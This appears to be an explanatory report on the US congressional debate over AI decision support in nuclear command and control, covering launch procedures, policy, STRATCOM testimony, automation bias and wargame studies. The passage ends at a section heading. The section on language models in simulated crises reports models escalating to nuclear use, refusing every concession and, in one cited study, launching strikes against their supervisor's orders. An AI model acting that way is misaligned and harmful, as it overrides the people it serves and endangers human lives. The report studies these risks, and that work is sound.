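# The US congressional debate over AI decision support in nuclear command and control

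## How the United States decides on and orders a nuclear launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which the United States would learn of a nuclear attack and send orders to its own nuclear forces. The military is replacing much of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing from Congress's non-partisan research staff, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them between 2025 and 2034. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces and operates NC3, plans to use artificial intelligence in this work. General Anthony Cotton, a former STRATCOM commander, described the purpose as "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and promised to keep a human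 in the loop, meaning that nothing would happen until a person took a necessary step.

Both sides of the debate in Congress reject AI that launches nuclear weapons, but they disagree about AI that informs or advises the people who decide. STRATCOM says people will continue to make every decision on nuclear use. Some legislators and arms-control groups respond that a person who relies on a machine's advice may be in control only in name. Much of the disagreement is about which steps of the launch process would use AI.

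### From detection to launch

The process starts with the Space-Based Infrared System, whose satellites and ground stations detect and track missile launches anywhere in the world. The Air Force began deploying the system in 2011, and the Space Force later took it over. Large radars on the ground separately detect and track missiles that may be heading for the United States.

Data from both kinds of sensor flow into the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which collates the readings so that the military can judge whether an attack on North America, or on US assets or allies, is under way. Under a rule called "dual phenomenology", the assessment draws on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, typically infrared and radar. This guards against false alarms because a fault or misleading light that produces a false launch on an infrared sensor is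 unlikely to produce a matching track on a radar.

If the warning looks real, or just unusual, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's principal military adviser) and other military leaders. According to a second Congressional Research Service briefing, *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, the officers then give the president their assessment of the possible attack and explain the options. The president may also consult allies, depending on the crisis.

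A military aide who stays close to the president carries a suitcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can then pick one of those plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to draw up an alternative. To order a strike, the president proves his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon, using codes that are reportedly on a card called the "biscuit", and then transmits the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM.

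STRATCOM carries out the order by preparing the weapons that the chosen option needs. The order has to reach the crews of bombers in the air, submarines under water, and missile silos across the Midwest. Hardened communications satellites and relay aircraft are meant to deliver it even after an attack on the United States has begun.

Few public figures exist for how long this process takes, and most of the commonly cited ones are missile flight times. The Congressional Research Service gives about 30 minutes for a long-range missile fired from Russian territory, and perhaps half that for one fired from a submarine closer to US shores. To retaliate before the incoming warheads damage its weapons or command system, the United States would have to complete every step from detection to launch within that time. The president's own share of it, by some analysts' estimates, would be under 10 minutes,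 which would have to cover hearing the assessment, weighing the options and choosing one.

If the president took ten minutes to decide, the 30-minute case would leave about 20 minutes for detecting and assessing the attack, convening the conference, authenticating and sending the order, and launching. The 15-minute case would leave about five. The briefing does not break down this remaining time by stage. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

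These numbers are for a large surprise attack that the president wants to answer before it lands. A president can also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea may well survive a first strike. A war might also escalate slowly out of a regional conflict, which would allow more time to decide. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so a president could order a strike with no missile in the air and no deadline.

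Analysts disagree about how much the short timetable matters. Critics of prompt launch note that the United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within the half hour would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that a president can always delay, and that presidents and advisers today would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. If minutes are scarce, AI software that saves time looks valuable, but people also have less time to check its output.

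### What the president decides and what STRATCOM's commander decides

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, an arrangement known as sole authority. The Congressional Research Service treats this power as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history from the Federation of American Scientists, an independent think tank, describes the power slightly differently, as resting largely on policy tradition, with the constitutional role as its usual legal support. The difference matters to legislators because a tradition is easier to legislate against than a constitutional power.

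In July 1945, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the written directive to use atomic weapons on Japan. Knight-Boyle finds little sign that President Truman was involved in that directive, but he took control of further use that August. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required", and the Defense Department reaffirmed the principle in a 2024 report to Congress. Some members of Congress want to narrow this power through bills such as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025. That debate is separate from the one over AI, although both concern how much should depend on one person's judgement in a few minutes.

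The president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. STRATCOM's commander, currently Admiral Richard Correll, has no vote in the decision. General John Hyten told senators at his confirmation hearing for the post that his job would be to give advice and that the authority to order a launch lay with the president. General Mark Milley wrote in a 2021 memorandum to Congress that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command for a launch.

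Officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders. Robert Kehler, another former STRATCOM commander, has written that they must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

The commander of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM) does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but STRATCOM advises the president, drafts alternatives to the prepared plans and executes the order. Since a 2018 review, its commander has also been the single operational commander for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An AI tool that STRATCOM adopts for its staff would therefore affect the advice and options the president receives, even if the president never used it.

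### Informing, advising and authorising

A machine could do three different jobs in this process, and the debate gets muddled when people say "AI in nuclear command and control" without specifying which they mean.

Informing means helping to establish the facts, such as whether missiles have been launched, how many and where they are heading. Advising means helping to choose a response by drafting options, comparing their likely consequences or recommending one. Authorising means giving the order to fire. "Decision support" covers informing and advising, since it refers to software that sorts, summarises, predicts or recommends for a person who then decides.

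Satellites and radars detect and track missiles, and the attack-assessment system collates their data before leaders receive an assessment. This automation is not new and need not involve AI in the modern sense. The Congressional Research Service does not specify which steps software completes alone and which an operator checks, so it is unclear from its account how large a change a given AI tool would be.

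People still do the advising, as the service describes it. Planners write the war plans in advance, officers explain them on the call, and STRATCOM's staff prepare alternatives if there is time. Only the president can authorise a launch. Software that drafted or ranked responses during a crisis would change the advisory work more than software that cleaned up radar data.

Authorising a launch is fairly easy to distinguish from the other stages because it involves a code, a card and an order. It is much harder to separate informing the president from advising. Suppose a program reports a 95 per cent probability that a large attack is under way, and the president has eight minutes left. Even without a recommendation, that estimate makes some options look reasonable and others reckless. Critics therefore worry about the informing stage as well, particularly about automation bias, the tendency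 to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### The executive policies

Before Congress legislated on the subject, two Defense Department documents set out the relevant policy. Only the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, deals with nuclear weapons directly. In the passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

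The word "informing" makes the quoted commitment broader than a ban on machines that launch. It also requires a person in the warning and assessment stages, at least for actions that count as critical. But it sets no standard for what that person must do. An officer who glanced at a software assessment and passed it up the chain would arguably satisfy it, as would one who spent five minutes testing the assessment against the raw data.

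The United States and China made a narrower commitment in 2024 in a statement on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not address the information used to make that decision. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement.

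The other document is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general policy on autonomy in weapons. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012 (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase does not require manual human control, according to an analysis by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy bill. A person may assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

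The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Except for certain defensive and non-lethal types, these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it does not need this review. Its software may still find targets, alert the operator to them and prioritize them.

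The directive leaves a large gap for the nuclear debate. Its main restrictions apply to the selection of targets, and it places looser limits on software that assists the person who selects them. It has no separate rule for nuclear weapons. It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading includes a program that merges warning data or drafts response options for STRATCOM. Its most useful safeguards, such as data sources that personnel can audit and interfaces that trained operators can easily understand, would not apply to such a program.

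### Whether the two texts still stand

No formal posture review has replaced the 2022 one. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that the Trump administration would not conduct one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead, which the association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) contrasts with the 2022 review. The new review was still in progress in September, when Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported assurances from Colby and Correll that declaratory policy would not change. Declaratory policy mainly concerns when the United States might use nuclear weapons, so that assurance is weak evidence about the human-in-the-loop commitment. Nobody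 has publicly withdrawn or renewed the commitment in these exchanges.

The directive is less settled. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, so the 2023 wording may not be final.

Neither text needed a vote in Congress, and the executive branch can withdraw either without one. A posture review is the executive branch's own assessment of its nuclear policy. A directive is an instruction from the leaders of the Defense Department to their subordinates. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version, and a successor could approve a different one. President Trump's June memorandum took only one sentence to rescind the previous administration's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". Under a standard closing clause, the memorandum creates no right that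 anyone could enforce against the government in court.

Congress has mostly secured a right to be told about such changes. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days after altering Directive 3000.09 and, under a newer provision that Basumallik and colleagues describe, must notify them within 30 days after waiving it. The executive branch must also send Congress a summary of any changes to the president's guidance on the employment of nuclear weapons 60 days before they take effect, but it does not have to ask for consent. To make human control outlast a change of president, or a president's change of mind, legislators have to write it into a statute, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum.

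## What Strategic Command has told Congress AI would do

STRATCOM has told Congress fairly little in public about how it plans to use AI in NC3. The main text from General Cotton's time in command is the *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025), his written testimony for a hearing of the Senate's Strategic Forces subcommittee on 26 March 2025. It is more than 26 pages long, and six sentences, all on one page, are about AI.

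### Cotton's testimony

One of the six sentences is about cybersecurity. Cotton wrote that protecting NC3 in the long term would take "tailored incorporation" of AI and data analytics, so that staff notice problems sooner and respond in time.

The other five are about decisions and who makes them. The first is the line about enabling and accelerating human decisions. For that, Cotton said, STRATCOM needed data scientists who understood AI and could work at several levels of classification. He said new digital engineering tools might "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), and that AI would stay subordinate to human authority and accountability. Finally, he repeated, almost word for word, the 2022 posture review's commitment to keep a human in the loop.

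He did so two months after the Trump administration took office. This is decent evidence that the commitment survived the change of president, although a commander's testimony does not bind a president.

Cotton gave few other details. He named no AI tool, supplier or date, and he didn't specify whose decisions AI would speed up. They could be the president's, a STRATCOM planner's, or those of a technician watching a network for intruders. He wrote about AI in the future tense and about a gap still to bridge, which suggests that STRATCOM had not yet built much AI into its nuclear systems.

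No senator asked him about AI in the open session, and nobody else mentioned it, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2025). The nine senators who attended asked about bombers, a new sea-launched cruise missile, radio spectrum and missile defence.

The full committee had questioned Cotton for about two hours on 29 February 2024, with 23 senators present. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2024) records no mention of AI in that open session either. Senator Deb Fischer came closest when she asked how STRATCOM was working with the rest of the Pentagon to integrate "new technologies and new systems" into NC3. Cotton named no technology in his reply. He said the first task was to make sure the existing system could "fight through", then described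 closer ties with the Pentagon's acquisition, research and information chiefs, and a plan with milestones for the armed services to meet.

Both hearings continued in closed session, where senators may have asked about AI. But voters, outside experts and most other members of Congress cannot check any answers given there.

Cotton said more about AI to audiences outside Congress. In August 2024 he told reporters that AI is not permitted to authorise nuclear operations. That October he told an intelligence conference that "AI will enhance our decision-making capabilities." At a think-tank event in November he mentioned *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. Journalists and analysts can fairly cite these remarks as STRATCOM's position.

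### Correll's answers and the 2026 statement

Admiral Correll was STRATCOM's deputy commander before succeeding Cotton. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, which he answered in writing before his confirmation hearing, includes eleven questions on NC3. They cover organisation, staffing, modernisation and cybersecurity. None is about AI, and Correll did not mention it in his answers to them.

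Correll promised to "explore all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to keep the NC3 network working under all conditions. In an answer about innovation, Correll also wrote of "leveraging data advantage for decision advantage". Either phrase could include AI, but either could describe technology without it, such as a better database. Correll answered only "Yes" when asked whether the president should have sole authority over nuclear use.

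STRATCOM's language became stronger after Correll took command in December 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that Correll had told the House Armed Services Committee's strategic forces subcommittee that AI, autonomous weapons, quantum communications and sensors were changing the character of war. In his statement that month, Correll called AI "integral" to STRATCOM's mission.

Cotton had described AI a year earlier as something STRATCOM still had to adopt, so "integral" is a change of emphasis. It is weaker evidence of a change in nuclear operations, because STRATCOM's six assigned responsibilities include conventional long-range strikes and military use of the radio spectrum. AI could be integral to analysing radio interference, for example, without playing any part in warning the president of an attack. Congress would need a list of the AI tools and what each one does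 to know how much had changed.

### Why the military wants it

STRATCOM's equipment is old, but the command can't switch any of it off while waiting for replacements. Cotton wrote that the country relies on "aging NC3 systems with a no-fail mission". New systems will have to run beside old ones for years, so staff will have to watch a mixed network for faults and intrusions. Software that spots unusual behaviour could help them.

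The amount of data is also growing. The "detect" part of NC3 uses radars, satellites and intelligence sources to report on the state of US forces as well as on a possible attack. Correll wants to add "non-traditional" sensors, from outside the established warning system, because real-time data from more sources could make warnings more accurate. General Stephen Whiting, who leads US Space Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2024 that the military monitors 45,000 objects in orbit. People can't read all of this data as it arrives, so software has to sort what they see first.

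The military's best argument for AI may be that it would give the president more time to think. North Korea's solid-fuel missiles can launch with much less warning than its older ones, according to Cotton, and Russia has hypersonic weapons that are hard to intercept. Whiting told senators in 2025 that current US systems are "optimized against traditional ballistic missiles" and that newer threats need tracking from space throughout their flight. If AI sped up the staff work enough to confirm an attack two minutes sooner, the president would have two more minutes to decide.

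Asked about losing radio frequencies that military radars use, Cotton similarly said that losing early detection "takes away decision space" from leaders.

The United States now has to deter two large nuclear rivals. Cotton put China's arsenal at more than 600 deliverable warheads and forecast over 1,000 by 2030. He said Russia had 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 2,000 shorter-range or other non-strategic ones. He also warned of simultaneous conflicts, in which a strike on one rival would use up weapons needed to deter the other.

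Having two opponents makes planning much harder. If planners had ten possible responses to each, they would have 100 pairs to consider. STRATCOM is also trying to combine nuclear plans with conventional strikes, cyber operations and action in space, which adds more combinations. A human staff could not work through them all during a short crisis. This is a good reason to want software that compares options, though Cotton did not present it as an argument for AI.

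These are strong reasons to improve NC3, but not all of them are reasons to use AI. Some of the president's time may go on getting people onto a secure call, and STRATCOM is already upgrading the conferencing system for that. Better sensors could also give earlier warning without changing how officers assess the data. To show that AI would help, STRATCOM would have to show how long each step takes now and how many minutes a particular tool would save.

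### What AI might do at each step

The uses under discussion range from predicting equipment faults to comparing nuclear options. STRATCOM sets requirements and engineering standards but would not normally buy the tools itself. The armed services buy and run most NC3 systems, and Air Force Global Strike Command alone provides 68 per cent of the capability. Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that STRATCOM's NC3 centre should not have even limited power to acquire systems. Legislators who ask only STRATCOM's commander about AI might therefore miss programmes in other budgets.

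**Maintenance.** Software would use repair records, the age of parts and equipment readings to predict what was likely to fail, so that crews could inspect or replace it. The need is clear, as Cotton reported that Minuteman III missiles suffer from ageing and obsolete parts, even though 98 per cent are mission capable. He did not mention AI in that context, so his testimony does not establish whether such a tool is planned or in use. This is probably the least controversial job, since a wrong prediction would usually cause an unnecessary inspection or leave a fault for the next routine check.

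**Watching for cyberattacks.** AI would monitor activity on NC3 networks and flag possible intrusions for cyber defence staff to investigate and respond to. Cotton's testimony explicitly links AI to this work, but as a plan. STRATCOM is also running a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress ordered, to improve monitoring at individual sites and across the whole network. Cotton wrote that the pilot could work with other analytic tools, but not that it used AI, so it would be a mistake to count it as an AI system in testing.

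**Sorting sensor data.** A program would combine infrared, radar and perhaps other readings into one picture of what was in flight, which warning officers would use to assess a possible attack and brief their superiors. Software already combines the data, but it belongs to Space Command, which also runs the sensors and the Missile Warning Center. STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the overall warning system. The public testimony from Cotton, Correll and Whiting does not establish whether the existing software uses modern AI. Correll described extra sensors as part of the system's long-term future.

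**Filtering false missile tracks** is a narrower job with higher stakes. The software would remove possible tracks it judged to be false, or give each one a score, and warning officers would concentrate on what was left. A stricter filter would spare them more false alarms but would be more likely to hide a real missile.

Small error rates could matter a great deal. If a filter examined 1,000 false tracks a day and wrongly passed one in 10,000, officers would see a false missile about once every ten days. They might manage that easily if a second type of sensor usually exposed the mistake, but the problem would be much worse if the same software had processed both sensors' data.

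Cotton gave senators no error rates or test results for any AI tool in the written statement or either open hearing. He also did not explain who would decide how strict a filter should be. Correll promised "comprehensive end-to-end testing" and operational certification for systems that support attack warning. That ought to cover an AI filter, but he did not describe what a filter would have to achieve to pass. Without error rates or test results, Congress can't tell whether a filter would be better than the officers and conventional software it was meant to help.

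Software for routing messages would take in a message and the condition of each communications link, then choose a path that avoided damage or jamming. It might suggest the path to an operator, but it would probably send the message itself, because waiting for a person at every relay would take too long. Cotton described new relay aircraft, satellite links and radio equipment for reaching submarines, but did not mention AI in connection with them.

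Routing could involve less human control than any of the jobs that come before the president's decision, though it may look safer because it comes afterward. Cotton promised a human in the loop for every action critical to "executing" the president's decision, and choosing the path for a launch order might well count as one. If so, an operator may have to approve the path each time. Otherwise, the promise is narrower than it appears because it leaves out routing.

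A planning program would compare response options, and perhaps rank them, based on the available forces, possible targets, the president's objectives and estimates of how an enemy might react. STRATCOM's planners would use it first, and the commander would then use it to advise the president. Cotton's phrase about enabling and accelerating decisions could include such a program, but he didn't tell the subcommittee that one existed.

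In written answers, Correll said a recommendation to use strategic forces should take into account the president's objectives, the position of US forces, the consequences of using or not using them, and the effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. The program would have to deal with these factors, and any recommendation would also have to comply with the law of armed conflict. Software can readily work out which bombers are available and how long they would take to arrive. The consequences of an attack are much harder to predict because they depend on what frightened officials in another government do next.

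It is also hard to tell when this kind of support becomes a recommendation. A program that lists twelve options by flight time mostly supplies facts. One that sorts them by expected deaths or by the risk of retaliation relies on a judgement about what matters. One that shows the president's advisers only three of the twelve makes part of the choice for them. All three programs would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and Cotton did not tell senators which of them STRATCOM would accept.

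## How AI advice could mislead commanders or speed escalation

Critics of AI in NC3 mostly worry that a person will order a nuclear strike based on bad advice from a machine. In the scenario they describe, software reports a nuclear attack, an extremely rare event, without indicating any uncertainty. The people who receive the report have a few minutes to check it. They accept it because the software has usually been right before, and the president orders retaliation for an attack that never happened.

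Daryl Kimball, executive director of the Arms Control Association, gave one of the fullest recent versions of this argument in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a July speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates. He argued that AI would let the military work faster, but that the speed could weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. A president with little time might receive a menu of responses drawn up by algorithms. Kimball also cited Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that using AI to merge many sources of data "may create false confidence" in the result. In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball added that AI systems are known for projecting confidence when they are wrong. He considers keeping a human in the loop necessary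 but not sufficient.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, published a milder version of this argument in November. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) accepted that AI might make warnings more accurate. But detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, because that judgement requires political and military context that the software may lack.

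The accident happens only if several things go wrong together. A better detector, a second sensor, ten more minutes or one sceptical officer could prevent it. The argument's strength therefore depends on how likely each failure is, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### A rare event and a confident alarm

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one alert in 100,000 were a real attack, a program that caught 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of other alerts would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack it caught.

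Out of 10 million alerts, 100 would be real attacks, and the program would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 flagged alerts would be real, or about 1 per cent. An officer who knew the program caught 99 per cent of attacks might easily assume a flagged alert was 99 per cent likely to be an attack.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so an alert that both sensors flagged would be real about 91 per cent of the time. This is why the military has a rule of checking infrared readings against radar.

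The benefit shrinks quickly if the same cause can trigger false alarms in both sensors. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second, about 1,000 false alarms would pass both checks, and a doubly confirmed alert would be real only about 9 per cent of the time.

AI could create shared causes of this kind even if the infrared and radar instruments stayed separate. One program might process both sets of readings. Two programs might have been trained on the same simulated attacks, or one might use the other's output. Kimball also raises the possibility that an adversary could corrupt a system's training data. Officers would still see two confirmations and might not know that both came from one error.

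How much to trust a flag also depends on world events. If one alert in 1,000 were real during a severe crisis, the same flag from the same single detector would be right about half the time. A program that receives only sensor data cannot adjust for the crisis. People can, but they may also be too ready to see an attack during one.

Supporters of AI reasonably reply that it may reduce the number of false alarms. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to estimate from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other programs might compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. In the invented example, cutting the rate of wrong flags tenfold would raise the share of flagged alerts that were real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, even without a second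 sensor.

Such an improvement would be hard to prove for the event that matters most, a large nuclear attack on the United States. Developers can test a program on missile trials and simulations, but nobody has data from an attack of that kind. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) sees benefits from AI in maintenance and planning but treats some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. A program that has learned from examples can fail on something unlike any of them, and a real attack might well look unlike the simulations.

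### The officer who doubted the computer

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors quickly whether the attack was real. He correctly told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

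Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had not been certain the alarm was false.

Both sides of the debate can cite the Petrov case. The Soviet software was not AI in the modern sense. A better program might have recognised the reflected sunlight, or it might have made the same mistake if its developers had no examples of that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Petrov relied on knowledge from outside the satellite data and on a separate radar report. An officer who received a single merged assessment would find it harder to do the same. An officer would also have less reason to doubt a system that had worked well for ten years than Petrov had to doubt his.

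### How often people follow bad advice

Petrov's case is a single incident, so it cannot show how often people override a machine that is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this question with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

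People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. People who had failed every practice round of the task switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores.

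These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they may seem, because changing an answer after good advice is sensible. In addition, the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

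This supports the military's reply that training can reduce overreliance, but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to attend West Point, the cadets may have differed from the civilians in other ways, and the two surveys were three years apart. Even the better group had an error rate of about one in twelve, which is uncomfortable if the advice concerns a nuclear attack.

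The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Relying more on a tested tool is sensible, but officers can do so only if they know how well the tool performed in its tests. STRATCOM has not publicly given Congress such results.

The experiment measured whether people acted on wrong advice, but not whether they missed something because the machine gave no alert. A filter that removed a real missile track would cause the second kind of error, and a warning officer might have no advice to question.

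Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for nuclear warning, because a good system could be right every day for years before its first serious mistake. By then, its users would have had little practice at spotting its errors.

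In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for identifying friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The Patriot crews were in the loop in the sense that most official promises use the term, but they did not prevent the shootdowns.

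In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people aboard. Participants in the West Point study also rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 per cent of trials and civilians in about 45 per cent. Some may have felt sure of their first answer, so these figures do not measure distrust of AI alone. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the danger would disappear without the machine.

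Another reply is that AI would give people more time to check its output, but recent experience suggests that commanders may not use the time that way. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken. Kahn and colleagues call such tools a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. At least part of the time saved went into a faster campaign. A president facing a possible attack would have different incentives, but faster software would not guarantee a longer discussion.

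### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have run experiments to see what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would do if they made the decisions themselves.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional countries interacting over 14 turns. In each simulation, the same language model ran all eight countries. The study tested five models in three scenarios, running each model ten times per scenario, for a total of 150 simulations. The countries could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack.

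GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. Each simulation contained hundreds of actions, however, and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation in the neutral scenario. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of actions by GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Escalation also came in sudden jumps that the researchers found hard to predict.

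All of these models are now old, as are those in Lamparth, Corso and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared language models with human experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended partly on the set-up, such as whether the researchers had the model simulate a discussion among the players or simply state their actions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, later described the models as significantly more aggressive than the humans and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

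Payne's own experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used newer models and a much more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. At least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent.

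| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose severe nuclear options short of all-out war. A rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one changed these to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

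GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A president responding to incoming missiles would also face a deadline, so a test without one might make a model look safer than it is. However, the games with deadlines also used different crisis stories, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

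The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some models may therefore have escalated to win the game rather than because they would advise a real president to do so. The study had no human players for comparison, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

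*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends the testing of models to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

These experiments provide little evidence about software that filters missile tracks. Such software doesn't have to use a language model, and a simulated president's decision to fire is no evidence of how often the software makes errors.

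The experiments are more relevant to software that drafts or ranks a president's options. A model that never chooses a concession when it plays the leader might also leave concessions off a list it prepares for a real leader. Kimball has a similar concern that menus of options from an algorithm would neglect creative human solutions. Rivera and colleagues warn that people could carry out a model's proposals with so little thought that the model was effectively in charge. But neither their simulations nor Payne's included human decision-makers. A more useful test would give officers a list of options from either a model or human staff and measure whether the source changed what they recommended.

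### Escalation without a mistake

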